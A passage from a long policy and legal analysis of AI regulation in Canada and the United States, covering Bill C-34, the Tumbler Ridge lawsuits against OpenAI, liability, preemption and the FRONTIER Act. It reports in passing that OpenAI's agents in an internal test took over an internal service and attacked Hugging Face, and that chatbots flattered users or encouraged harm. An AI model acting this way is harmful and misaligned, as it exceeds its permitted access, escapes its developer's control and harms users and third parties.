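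The main objection is that a duty to report would produce many false reports. If five million Canadians used a chatbot and its monitoring wrongly flagged one in 10,000 of them each year, police would receive 500 reports about people who were planning nothing. Some of those people would be writers or patients describing intrusive thoughts, and an unexpected police visit can be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis. O'Leary described referrals as difficult decisions that pit users' privacy against public safety. Fear of a report could also stop people from telling a chatbot that they need help.

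A high threshold and human review would reduce these problems. The social media plan already uses a possible threshold, "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk that someone will commit an act causing death or serious bodily harm. Parliament could require companies to notify police when that threshold is met, perhaps only in cases that a trained person has reviewed. OpenAI says it would now refer the June account under its own criteria, so a statutory duty would require little more of it in a similar case, but it would prevent the company from quietly raising its threshold again.

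AIDA would not have filled this gap either. It required that reports of likely material harm go to a minister, who does not respond to threats of violence. Even if AIDA had passed in January 2025, its regulations would probably not have been ready by the day of the shooting.

### A dangerous model inside a lab

In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents were running in an internal test with no public users, so they were not "publicly accessible in Canada" and would not have been a chatbot service under Bill C-34. The duties OpenAI would have as the operator of ChatGPT would not extend to its unreleased models.

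The bill would cover only some of the dangers a released model poses. The category of terrorism content includes training or expertise that helps someone commit an act of terrorism, so it could cover a chatbot that gave a terrorist instructions for a biological weapon. None of the seven categories mentions cyberattacks, theft of model weights or a model that evades its developer's control. A company that sells access to its model only through other firms' software might also fall outside the definition, which would leave those firms responsible for the chatbots they build.

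AIDA would have come closer to covering the lab, because it applied to the design and development of AI systems as well as their release.

| | AIDA, as introduced in 2022 | Bill C-34, as introduced in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Dead since January 2025 | Pending before the House heritage committee |
| AI companies covered | Those responsible for high-impact systems | Operators of regulated public chatbots |
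| Main duties | Assess and reduce risks, monitor safeguards, report material harm | Reduce harmful content and behaviour, interrupt in a crisis, submit a safety plan |
| Who checks | A minister and a commissioner from the same department | Digital Safety Commission |
| Maximum penalty for the main duties | C$10 million or 3 per cent of global revenue, after conviction | Same amounts, imposed by the commission |
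| Unreleased models | Possibly covered, if regulations made them high-impact | Apparently not covered |
| Left to regulations | Which systems are high-impact | Which chatbots are regulated, and many of the detailed measures |

Even AIDA would have been hard to apply to a test in San Francisco. A Canadian minister would have had to show that the work was part of international trade and then get an American company to obey an order about computers outside Canada. The minister's strongest practical threat would have been to stop the company from selling the system to Canadians.

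To cover internal models, Canada could add a short provision to Bill C-34 requiring frontier developers that do business in the country to send the Canadian AI Safety Institute the framework, incident report or audit they already produce for an American state. This would cost the companies little, but it would not fit well in a bill about online conversations and might need its own legislation.

### Criticism and the government's replies

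AI safety advocates have given the bill qualified support. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who founded AI Governance and Safety Canada, called it an "important first step" but said its value would depend on careful drafting and on how the government implemented the regulations, Global News reported. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist in British Columbia, said the government would need to do more about sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter and agree with its user, according to rdnewsNOW's *AI safety advocates say bill a good first step on regulation* (2026). The bill does not prohibit sycophancy itself. Its clause on manipulation concerns emotional attachment that may lead to withdrawal or a break with reality, and a chatbot can endorse a user's bad plan without causing either.

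Michael Geist, the law professor who objects to how much the bill leaves to regulations, has focused on the age limit for social media. The commission may exempt a platform that protects children well, but Geist points out that the bill contains no criteria or timeline for exemptions and that the commission does not exist yet. Millions of people might therefore have to prove their age to platforms that are later exempted. Sookman, a technology lawyer, compares the bill's reliance on regulations to AIDA's, but he credits the government with avoiding AIDA's broader approach, which he considers flawed.

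The comparison with AIDA is only partly fair. MPs voting on AIDA's original text could not tell what kinds of system it covered, whereas Bill C-34 defines a chatbot and spells out several duties, including that a regulated chatbot must interrupt a suicidal user. But MPs still can't tell which chatbots will be regulated or whether companies will ever have to call police, the questions that Tumbler Ridge made most pressing.

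The Canadian Civil Liberties Association fears that companies will suppress lawful speech to avoid large penalties, Global News reported. Conservative MP Roman Baber said the bill defines hateful content more broadly than criminal law does. Josh Dehaas of the Canadian Constitution Foundation told the heritage committee that companies could not know in advance which of their decisions the commission would criticize, so they would restrict more than they needed to. A cautious chatbot company might likewise make its product refuse to discuss suicide or violence at all, even with a novelist or a worried parent.

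Culture Minister Marc Miller replied that the bill's protections for expression are adequate. Under the bill, social media operators need not take measures that "unreasonably or disproportionately limit users' expression". Pollak writes in *Ottawa's online bill would regulate U.S. platforms* that the government's formal assessment of the bill under the Charter of Rights and Freedoms relies on that provision. The provision gives companies a defence if the commission demands too much, but it does not stop them from removing lawful speech on their own initiative.

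Child protection witnesses urged MPs to move quickly. Charlotte Moore Hepburn, a pediatrician at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children, testified on November 19 that chatbots had given children detailed advice on overdosing, according to CityNews' *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking as they urge MPs to pass digital* (2026). Conservative MP Andrew Lawton challenged her with a report from the institute where she is medical director, which found that age bans can be counterproductive. She answered that the report considered a ban alone, whereas Bill C-34 combines a ban with a regulator and rules on safe design.

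Niki Sharma, then British Columbia's attorney general, also asked Ottawa to change the Criminal Code. The federal justice minister's office replied in September that criminal law already applies to technology companies as it does to others, and pointed to Bill C-34, according to CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026). A few days later, Prime Minister Mark Carney said Parliament would address AI safety during the current session. It was unclear whether he meant Bill C-34 or something new.

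### The bill's progress by December 2026

Bill C-34 passed second reading on October 29, according to Rebel News, a right-wing outlet that opposes the bill. The House heritage committee planned at least 16 hours of hearings, starting the week of November 16. The committee still had the bill in early December, and there was no public report that it had adopted any amendments.

The United States could complicate the bill's path, because most of the companies it covers are American. The Trump administration said in 2025 that it would consider tariffs in response to foreign fines and rules that hurt American technology companies. Pollak, who also writes for Rebel News, reports that the administration criticized other Canadian digital laws in its 2026 trade agenda but had announced no response to Bill C-34.

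The chatbot duties would not take effect immediately on royal assent. According to Geist, Conservative MP Jacob Mantle told the House that the government estimates it would need 12 to 18 months or more to appoint the commission and prepare its rules. If the bill became law in June 2027, the commission might not be ready to enforce the duties until the second half of 2028, about three years after OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge account.

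## Liability and the use of existing law

Courts in Canada and the United States can already hold a frontier lab responsible under laws much older than AI, even though Canada may not enforce Bill C-34's chatbot duties for another two years and no American statute makes a lab pay the people its models harm. A civil claimant has to show that the case is more likely true than not, which is a lower standard than the proof beyond a reasonable doubt that a prosecutor needs.

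### Negligence and the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

To win a negligence case, a claimant must prove that the company owed them a duty of reasonable care, that it fell short of that standard, and that this caused their injury. Duty is often the hardest part to prove when a user hurts somebody else, because courts seldom require one person to protect a stranger from another person's crime. Causation is also difficult to prove because the user chose to act, and because a chatbot may produce different answers to the same question, so a claimant can't find out what a safer model would have produced just by rerunning the conversation.

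The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits raise all of these problems. The first seven were filed in a San Francisco federal court in April 2026 and accused OpenAI of negligence and of supplying a dangerously defective version of ChatGPT, according to Ta Nea's *Οικογένειες θυμάτων μηνύουν την OpenAI για χρήση του ChatGPT από τον δράστη* (2026). Witnesses announced 30 more around the start of September. David Eby, then British Columbia's premier, blamed OpenAI for walking away from mediation, according to the Winnipeg Free Press's *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

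British Columbia sued OpenAI on September 21, alleging negligence, a defective product and "aiding and abetting a mass shooting". It wants the company to cover costs that include a new secondary school, according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*. The province's government has since changed. CityNews reported that Niki Sharma, the departing attorney general, urged the incoming premier, Lorne Doerkson, to continue the case. He does not appear to have answered publicly yet.

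The claimants allege that two OpenAI employees considered the threat credible and recommended contacting Canadian authorities, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). OpenAI says it concluded that the account did not meet its threshold for calling police. Proving the allegation would help show that OpenAI could foresee the danger, but the claimants would still need to establish that it had a duty to act.

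One claimant, whose wife died in the attack, relies on a California rule requiring psychotherapists to protect people whom a patient seriously threatens. OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, replied on November 18 that neither they nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. The rule also generally applies only when the victim is reasonably identifiable, which may be why OpenAI stressed that none of the account's more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. OpenAI added that, starting in November 2025, use of the account fell from about 30 messages a day to about three, Infobae reports.

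OpenAI and the province have also disputed access to evidence. In September, Sharma said OpenAI had refused to share the shooter's chat history with the province (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, 2026). The RCMP, Canada's national police force, said every company it had asked for information had complied (Narcity, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*). By November, the court dispute was over public access to more than 4,000 pages of chats. OpenAI wants them sealed to protect the police investigation, while the province proposes redacting only the sensitive parts.

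### Where Canadians can sue

OpenAI wants the cases moved to British Columbia. It argues that the cases concern the province's police, schools and mental health services, and that the witnesses and records are there, according to Weichel's *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026). The province replies that the chat logs and OpenAI's internal review records, which it considers the most important evidence, are in the United States, as Capriel reported in *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US* (2026). Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley is due to hear OpenAI's motion on December 17.

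Where the cases are heard could greatly affect what OpenAI would pay if it lost. Canada's Supreme Court capped damages for pain and suffering in 1978, and with inflation the cap is now somewhat above C$400,000. British Columbia's wrongful death statute compensates families mainly for lost financial support, not grief. The United States has no comparable national cap, and juries there can award large punitive damages. A California court could still decide to apply British Columbia's law to some issues, so keeping the cases in California would not guarantee awards at American levels.

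OpenAI has argued that an American court is the better place to hear a different case, in which Canadian news publishers sued it in Ontario for allegedly using their articles to train ChatGPT without permission. On November 13 the Ontario Court of Appeal let the case proceed in Ontario. It found a "good arguable case" that some OpenAI companies carry on business in the province, according to Oyen Wiggs Green & Mutala's *Goliath v. Goliath* (2026). The two positions are not strictly inconsistent, since the witnesses and conduct are in different places in each case. The ruling should help other Canadians who want to sue a foreign lab at home, though it does not decide whether OpenAI infringed copyright.

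Existing copyright law can also cost a lab a great deal. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay US$1.5 billion to settle authors' claims over pirated books, 1,500 times SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation. A federal judge in Manhattan is now considering whether training on copyrighted works is lawful, in the main American litigation against OpenAI (Hendrix, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, 2026).

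### When a chatbot counts as a product

In most American states, a claimant can also sue over a defective product, often without proving that its maker was careless. The claimant must show that the design was unsafe or the warnings inadequate, and that the defect caused the injury. An engineer can examine a car's brakes, but a chatbot's answer comes from billions of learned numbers, and it may be impossible to identify the part that failed. Claimants therefore challenge design choices, such as training a model to agree with its users, and argue that a safer design was feasible.

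Canada's common-law provinces have no equivalent strict liability for products, so claimants normally have to prove negligence. Quebec's Civil Code, by contrast, makes manufacturers liable for safety defects unless they can prove a defence, for example that the victim knew of the defect.

OpenAI argues in the Tumbler Ridge cases that ChatGPT is a changing online service, not a tangible product. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025, sued the company and allege that ChatGPT encouraged him. OpenAI blamed his "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of the chatbot, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. A misuse defence is weaker if the company knew that vulnerable teenagers were using its product this way.

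OpenAI also argues that the First Amendment protects chatbot conversations. It faces the same dispute in a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI says it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone. One victim's widow has replied that free speech does not shield OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. On November 25, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the amended claims, according to Mathur-Ashton's *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (2026).

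In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother sue Character Technologies, whose chatbot her son had used before his suicide. The judge declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. She allowed product liability claims about the app's design, but not about the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning, and other judges are free to disagree.

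AI labs might also use Section 230 as a defence. This US federal law protects websites from most liability for what their users post, but the protection is harder to claim for a chatbot because it composes its own answers.

### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products under federal law and make developers liable for harm caused by careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express promise about the system, or a defect that made it unreasonably dangerous. Injured people could sue individually or as a class, and the US attorney general and state attorneys general could also sue.

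Under the bill, a business that used someone else's AI system would be liable mainly if it had substantially changed the system or intentionally misused it. Developers could not use their terms of service to escape liability, and foreign developers would have to appoint an American agent to receive lawsuits. States could keep stronger protections.

In a case like Tumbler Ridge, the bill would prevent OpenAI from arguing that ChatGPT is not a product. The families would still have to prove that a defect caused the shooting, and Congress cannot remove a First Amendment defence by statute. The bill also offers little to a government whose citizens want faster action, because it works only through lawsuits after harm has occurred.

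The bill appears to have stayed in the Senate Judiciary Committee without a vote, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3. Durbin is leaving the Senate the same day, so any new version will need another lead Democratic sponsor.

### Consumer protection suits by the states

State attorneys general have an easier case to prove than a bereaved family, because in a deception case they generally have to show that a company misled consumers about something important, not that its chatbot caused a particular death. Eight states sued OpenAI separately on October 14, 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They allege that it misrepresented ChatGPT's safety and that the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, reinforced delusions and encouraged users to hurt themselves or others. Florida had sued in June. All eight attorneys general in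 the October group except Arizona's are Republicans, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

OpenAI says it has built protections for young users and wants policies that cover the whole industry, "not just one company", according to Levy's *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026). The states hope to repeat their success against Meta, which agreed in August to a US$18 billion settlement over children's safety on its social networks.

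Oregon followed on November 17 with a claim for at least US$2.035 billion, according to Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026), a partisan account critical of the suit. The state cites outside testing in which ChatGPT for Teens offered no help in 25 per cent of more than 200 exchanges that called for a crisis response. With such tests, the state does not have to explain a single unpredictable conversation, though OpenAI can dispute how the testers chose their prompts. The damages figure may be harder to defend because it reportedly depends on how many Oregon children use or can use ChatGPT, and many of them have presumably suffered no injury.

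Oregon and the eight states also allege a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with the public's health or safety. California makes the same claim over the Hugging Face attack. Courts disagree about how broadly this doctrine applies. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court rejected a public nuisance claim against an opioid manufacturer and threw out a US$465 million judgment.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

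The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed an investigation of AI labs on September 30, 2026, a day after the White House Accord. The investigation covers OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluator METR, according to Capelouto and Gold's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (2026). In October, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, the agency subpoenaed the two companies for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, and it reportedly plans to question top executives.

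An investigation is not a finding of wrongdoing. To win a case, the FTC would need to show that a company engaged in a deceptive or unfair practice. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. These tests fit a false claim about a chatbot's safety better than a dangerous internal experiment that has not yet hurt any consumer.

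| Public body | Law it uses | What it can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission | Ban on unfair or deceptive practices | Documents and testimony; orders to change conduct; usually no fine for a first violation |
| State attorneys general | State consumer law and public nuisance | Court orders and penalties, often with restitution |
| Privacy Commissioner of Canada | Federal privacy law | Recommendations; the Federal Court can then order changes and award damages |
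| British Columbia and Alberta commissioners | Provincial privacy laws | Binding orders |
| Quebec's Commission d'accès à l'information | Quebec's private-sector privacy law | Binding orders and large penalties |

The FTC has sometimes required companies to delete models as part of a settlement. In 2021, for example, it made Everalbum, a photo app, delete facial recognition models built from its users' pictures. For a frontier lab, losing a model could cost far more than a fine.

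### Privacy law and what Quebec adds

The central issue in a Canadian privacy case is usually whether a company had valid consent, or a legal exception, to collect and use someone's personal information. A person may struggle to prove that a lab trained a model on their information, because labs rarely publish their full training data. Even if a complaint succeeds, the violation may be hard to remedy, because a company cannot delete a person's information from a trained model the way it can from a database.

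The federal privacy commissioner and counterparts in Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta opened a joint investigation of ChatGPT in 2023. They can share evidence, but Quebec has the strongest powers to act on the findings. Its commission can impose penalties of up to C$10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. For serious offences, prosecutors can seek fines in court of up to C$25 million or 4 per cent. Four per cent of Alphabet's 2024 revenue is about US$14 billion, more than the maximum under Bill C-34.

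When a company makes a decision about someone entirely by automated means, Quebec also requires it to tell them, explain the main factors behind the decision if asked, and let them present their views to an employee who can review it. People can claim at least C$1,000 in punitive damages for an unlawful violation of their privacy that was intentional or grossly negligent. These rules would help someone refused a loan by an AI system, but they would not apply if a model broke into another company's servers without touching personal information.

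### British Columbia's request to change the Criminal Code

The Criminal Code already prohibits helping or encouraging someone to commit a crime, but these offences require a guilty state of mind. To convict a company of aiding a shooting, prosecutors would have to show that someone meant to help and that this person's intent counts as the company's. A chatbot is not a legal person, so its words cannot supply that intent.

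Criminal negligence is a closer fit. Prosecutors would need to prove wanton or reckless disregard for other people's lives, and they could rely on a failure to act only if the law imposed a duty to act. To convict a company, they would also have to show that a responsible senior officer fell far below the expected standard of care. At a lab, responsibility for one of a model's answers may be spread across the people who trained the model, set its safeguards and reviewed the user's account.

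Sharma asked Ottawa in September for changes that would create "a clearer pathway for human and corporate accountability for the actions of AI", Narcity reported. The federal justice minister's office considers existing law "technology-neutral", and Robert Diab, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University, agrees that the Code needs no amendment. He told CityNews that Bill C-34 would make such cases easier to argue by giving AI companies specific legal duties.

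Diab's point is strongest where a chatbot encourages violence, because the bill would require its operator to reduce that risk. It is weaker where an operator decides not to call police, because the bill as introduced would not require that call. In civil cases, Canadian courts treat a breach of statute as evidence of negligence, but the breach does not automatically create liability, so a claimant would still have to prove causation. None of this would apply to the Tumbler Ridge shooting, which happened before the bill existed.

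### One victim and a catastrophe

Liability can work well when a harm has one identifiable victim. If a chatbot tells a patient to stop taking an essential medicine and the patient dies, the family may have the transcript, a doctor can explain the cause of death, and a large lab can pay damages. The prospect of paying damages gives every lab a reason to fix the problem without legislators having to specify how.

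A victim also has to know whom to sue. Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it until OpenAI told it. A hospital whose computers failed after a similar attack might never find out, so incident reports matter to civil claimants as well as regulators.

Liability gives a lab too little incentive to prevent a catastrophe if the damages would exceed its assets. Suppose a lab with US$100 billion in assets runs a 1-in-1,000 risk each year of causing an epidemic that costs US$5 trillion. The expected harm is US$5 billion a year. But the lab can lose only what it owns, so its expected payment is US$100 million a year, one-fiftieth as much. A company that cared only about liability would refuse to spend US$200 million a year on a safeguard that eliminated the risk, even though the safeguard would prevent US$5 billion a year in expected harm.

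Compulsory insurance could narrow this gap by making labs pay for the risk before anything goes wrong. An insurer would have reason to inspect a lab and charge more for weak security. There is a precedent in nuclear power, where American reactor operators must buy private cover and contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident, which together provide about US$16 billion. Canada makes the operators of its power reactors liable for up to C$1 billion regardless of fault and requires them to have the money available.

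Copying that model for AI would be difficult. Insurers have no record of AI catastrophes on which to base premiums, and one flaw could produce claims around the world on the same day. If California's law covers five to eight companies, as Brookings estimates, each would have to contribute US$2 billion to US$3.2 billion to match the American nuclear fund. A fund of that size would cover only 0.3 per cent of a US$5 trillion loss. A legal cap on liability, which nuclear operators also received, would leave the public to bear losses above the cap.

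Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has proposed punitive damages in smaller cases where a lab's conduct could easily have led to an uninsurable disaster. The lab would then pay for the larger risk while it was still able to. But the US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation awarded, which would limit the award after a near miss that caused little damage.

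The limits of damages and insurance strengthen the case for setting rules in advance. Some of the October lawsuits ask a judge to set such a rule by limiting OpenAI's development of self-improving models unless it can show that the models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). A state judge who granted the request would have to decide what counts as alignment and who should test for it, without a statute to guide them. The order would also bind only OpenAI.

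## State or federal rules: the dispute over preemption

A state judge may soon have to decide how OpenAI can develop its models, and three state legislatures have already written rules for the largest labs. Congress could take those decisions away from the states by passing a statute that overrides their laws. Members of Congress and the White House have tried several times since 2025 to limit state AI laws, but as of early December 2026 no federal statute had overridden a state's frontier AI law.

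### How federal law overrides state law

Preemption is express when a federal statute specifies which state laws it overrides. It is implied when the statute does not specify this but a court concludes that Congress intended to override state law. A court may find that federal rules are so thorough that they leave no room for state ones, as with radiation safety at nuclear plants. It may also find a conflict, either because nobody could obey both laws or because the state law obstructs Congress's goals.

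Suppose a state requires large frontier developers to be audited every six months, and Congress then requires an audit every year. If the federal statute does not mention state law, a lab can obey both by having two audits a year. To avoid the second audit, it would have to persuade a judge that the state rule obstructs the federal one.

A state might require a lab to be audited every six months while Congress requires a yearly audit. If the federal rule is a floor, the state can keep its six-month rule. If it is a ceiling, the state rule is void and the lab needs only one audit a year. Congress could also override the state rule without requiring any federal audit, and then the lab would not need one at all.

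### Attempts to limit state AI laws

The first major attempt, a 10-year moratorium on state AI laws, was of this last kind. House Republicans put it into the 2025 tax and spending bill, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1, 2025 to remove it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). MeriTalk's *Obernolte* reports that Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, later called the moratorium a "messaging amendment" and said he was "flabbergasted" when the House passed it. He still argues that the federal government should act first and define what states may regulate.

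President Trump and House Majority Leader Steve Scalise tried again that November to ban state AI regulation by adding the ban to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025). That attempt also failed.

Trump then acted alone, signing Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. The order directed a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and barred states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a US$42.5 billion federal program for broadband networks. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, threatened to sue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The order could pressure states into weakening their laws, but it could not void those laws, because a president cannot override state law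 without authority from the Constitution or Congress.

The order also called for a Federal Trade Commission policy statement explaining when, in the agency's view, the federal ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require AI models to alter truthful answers. A court could consider that view but would not have to accept it. On March 20, 2026, the White House published a framework in which it asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The framework has no legal force unless Congress enacts it.

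The suits over Colorado's AI Act are different because a court can block a state law. The 2024 act aimed to prevent discrimination by AI systems used in important decisions such as hiring and lending, and did not deal with catastrophic risks from frontier models. Colorado rewrote it in May 2026, shortly before its main duties were due to take effect. Judges seldom rule on provisions that a state has repealed, so the rewrite probably removed much of the dispute. No court appears to have issued a final ruling against the act. If a court ruled that such laws compel companies to speak, labs could use the decision to challenge the publication duties in SB 53.

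### The Great American AI Act

On June 4, 2026, Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have barred states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model", according to The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. States could still have regulated what happened after a company deployed a model.

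In return, developers with more than US$500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish safety frameworks and hire licensed auditors every six months. They would have had 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it threatened someone's life, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* reports that the draft would also have given CAISI, the federal body that tests models by agreement, a permanent legal basis and US$100 million a year for three years. The limits on states and the transparency and audit duties would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

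Trahan's office said the draft would preempt a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of another California law on watermarks. It said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, leaving state attorneys general to enforce the federal standards. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that the draft does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

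The line between development and deployment would also have been hard to draw. A state law forbidding chatbots to encourage self-harm seems to regulate deployment, but a company might have to retrain its model to comply. In a June 16 letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that the industry would "weaponize" the clause in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

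*Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that two software and technology trade groups supported the draft, while the AFL-CIO labour federation and the consumer group Public Citizen objected to its limits on states. The leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Some conservatives also disliked it, including Chip Roy, a Texas Republican who called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

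The sponsors then split the draft, partly because up to eight House committees could have claimed a role in a single bill. Eleven bills carried most of the package, and the House Science Committee approved its share in July, but none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The rules for frontier labs went into a separate bill.

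### Who the FRONTIER Act covers

Obernolte, Trahan and four co-sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on July 23. The House referred it to two committees, with Energy and Commerce as the main one, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers into three tiers, and each higher tier has all the duties of the one below it.

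| Tier | Who is in it | Duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Over the past 36 months, had revenue above US$50 million and spent at least US$1 billion on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; have a yearly audit; register; send summaries of internal risk |
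| Very large frontier developer | Over the past 36 months, had revenue above US$5 billion and spent at least US$10 billion on AI development | Hire a licensed organization to assess its safety continuously |

Counting spending as well as revenue would change which companies have the heavier duties. A lab with US$20 million in yearly revenue that spent US$2 billion a year on development would be a large developer under the bill, but not under California law. Covering such a lab is an improvement, since a lab can build a dangerous model before it has many customers. A company with US$600 million in yearly revenue that spent US$200 million a year on AI would be large under California law but not under the bill.

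The commerce secretary would appoint a new under secretary of commerce for AI security, who could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, only Congress could extend the law to those models.

### What labs would have to do

The federal bill's duty to publish a framework closely follows the state laws, except that the under secretary would have to set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment. Under SB 53, a company can comply with a plan that promises very little. The federal bill could end that if the regulations were demanding enough. Labs could still redact what they published, but would have to send the under secretary an unredacted copy.

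The bill's rules on false statements are narrower than SB 53's. They cover false statements that a company knowingly makes in its reports on new models. They also cover large developers' registration filings and the reports that very large developers must file after an outside assessment. SB 53 covers misleading statements about catastrophic risk wherever a developer makes them, as well as large developers' false claims about following their frameworks.

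The federal bill's yearly audit resembles the one in Illinois. An outside auditor would check whether the developer had followed its framework, and the developer would publish a redacted report. Illinois's auditors also check reports on new models and misleading statements, but the federal auditor would have better access, because the bill expressly entitles auditors to speak to staff and examine systems.

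Very large developers would also need a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether their safeguards were adequate. At least every six months, the organization would report to the company and the under secretary at the same time, so the company could not delay unfavorable findings. The company would have 14 days to explain how it would respond to any recommendations, and the organization would then have seven days to judge whether the planned response was enough.

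The standard for adequacy is loose because safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A company could justify a considerable danger by predicting that its model would cure several diseases. The bill also does not clearly require a company to carry out the recommendations, although regulations might. If the organization found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

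The incident rules are much broader than those in the states. A developer would have 72 hours, as in New York, to report any unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights or any loss of control of a model, even if nobody was hurt. If the takeover of an internal service by OpenAI's agents in July counted as loss of control, OpenAI would have had to report it before the agents attacked Hugging Face.

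Violations of these duties would carry a penalty of up to US$1 million a day. State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and sue under the federal law, but a federal lawsuit over the same violation would put theirs on hold.

### The federal power to stop a model

The bill would let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it by making new findings. The company could ask for a hearing within the department, but until a provisional order became final, a court could review it only on a constitutional claim. Violating an order could cost US$10 million a day, and a person who did so willfully could go to prison for up to 10 years.

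No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This seems designed to prevent a repeat of the Commerce Department's action in June 2026, when it used export controls to take two Anthropic models offline. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI criticizes the government for relying in that case on "ad hoc" powers never designed for frontier AI. The bill would provide clearer powers and require the secretary to publish final orders. But an administration could try to avoid the new procedure by citing a different reason, such as keeping technology from foreign rivals.

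### What section 9(b) would take from the states

Section 9(b) would bar states from adopting or enforcing any law that "imposes new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers manage those risks, and incident reports. Unlike the June draft, the bill sets no end date for this restriction, although some later news reports still describe it as lasting three years.

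The word "new" could cause years of litigation. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of laws the clause is meant to preempt. But California could argue that SB 53's obligations are not new, because they took effect before the federal bill. A company would reply that "adopt or enforce" plainly covers existing laws. Given the sponsors' summary, the company has the better argument, but Congress could settle the question by listing the state laws or setting a cutoff date.

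The clause also has no delayed start, so it would apparently override state laws as soon as the president signed the bill. Large developers would have a year to publish a federal framework and get their first audit, and the government would have 180 days to set up a way to receive incident reports. For several months, a lab that lost control of a model might not have to tell any state office, even though the federal reporting system might not exist yet.

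Several savings clauses would protect other state laws. States could still enforce general laws that do not target AI developers, regulate how businesses and individuals use AI, protect minors from harmful AI products, and set rules for their own governments' purchases. California could therefore continue its public nuisance case against OpenAI. AB 1405, which will require California's AI auditors to register, would probably survive too, because it mainly regulates auditors, while section 9(b) concerns obligations on developers.

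### The competing proposals of November

On November 19, Trahan released a summary of a revised bill with what she calls "floor preemption", which would leave in place state laws that protect people more than the federal law does. Broadband Breakfast reported that she had not published the full text by November 29. The new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement, according to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues.

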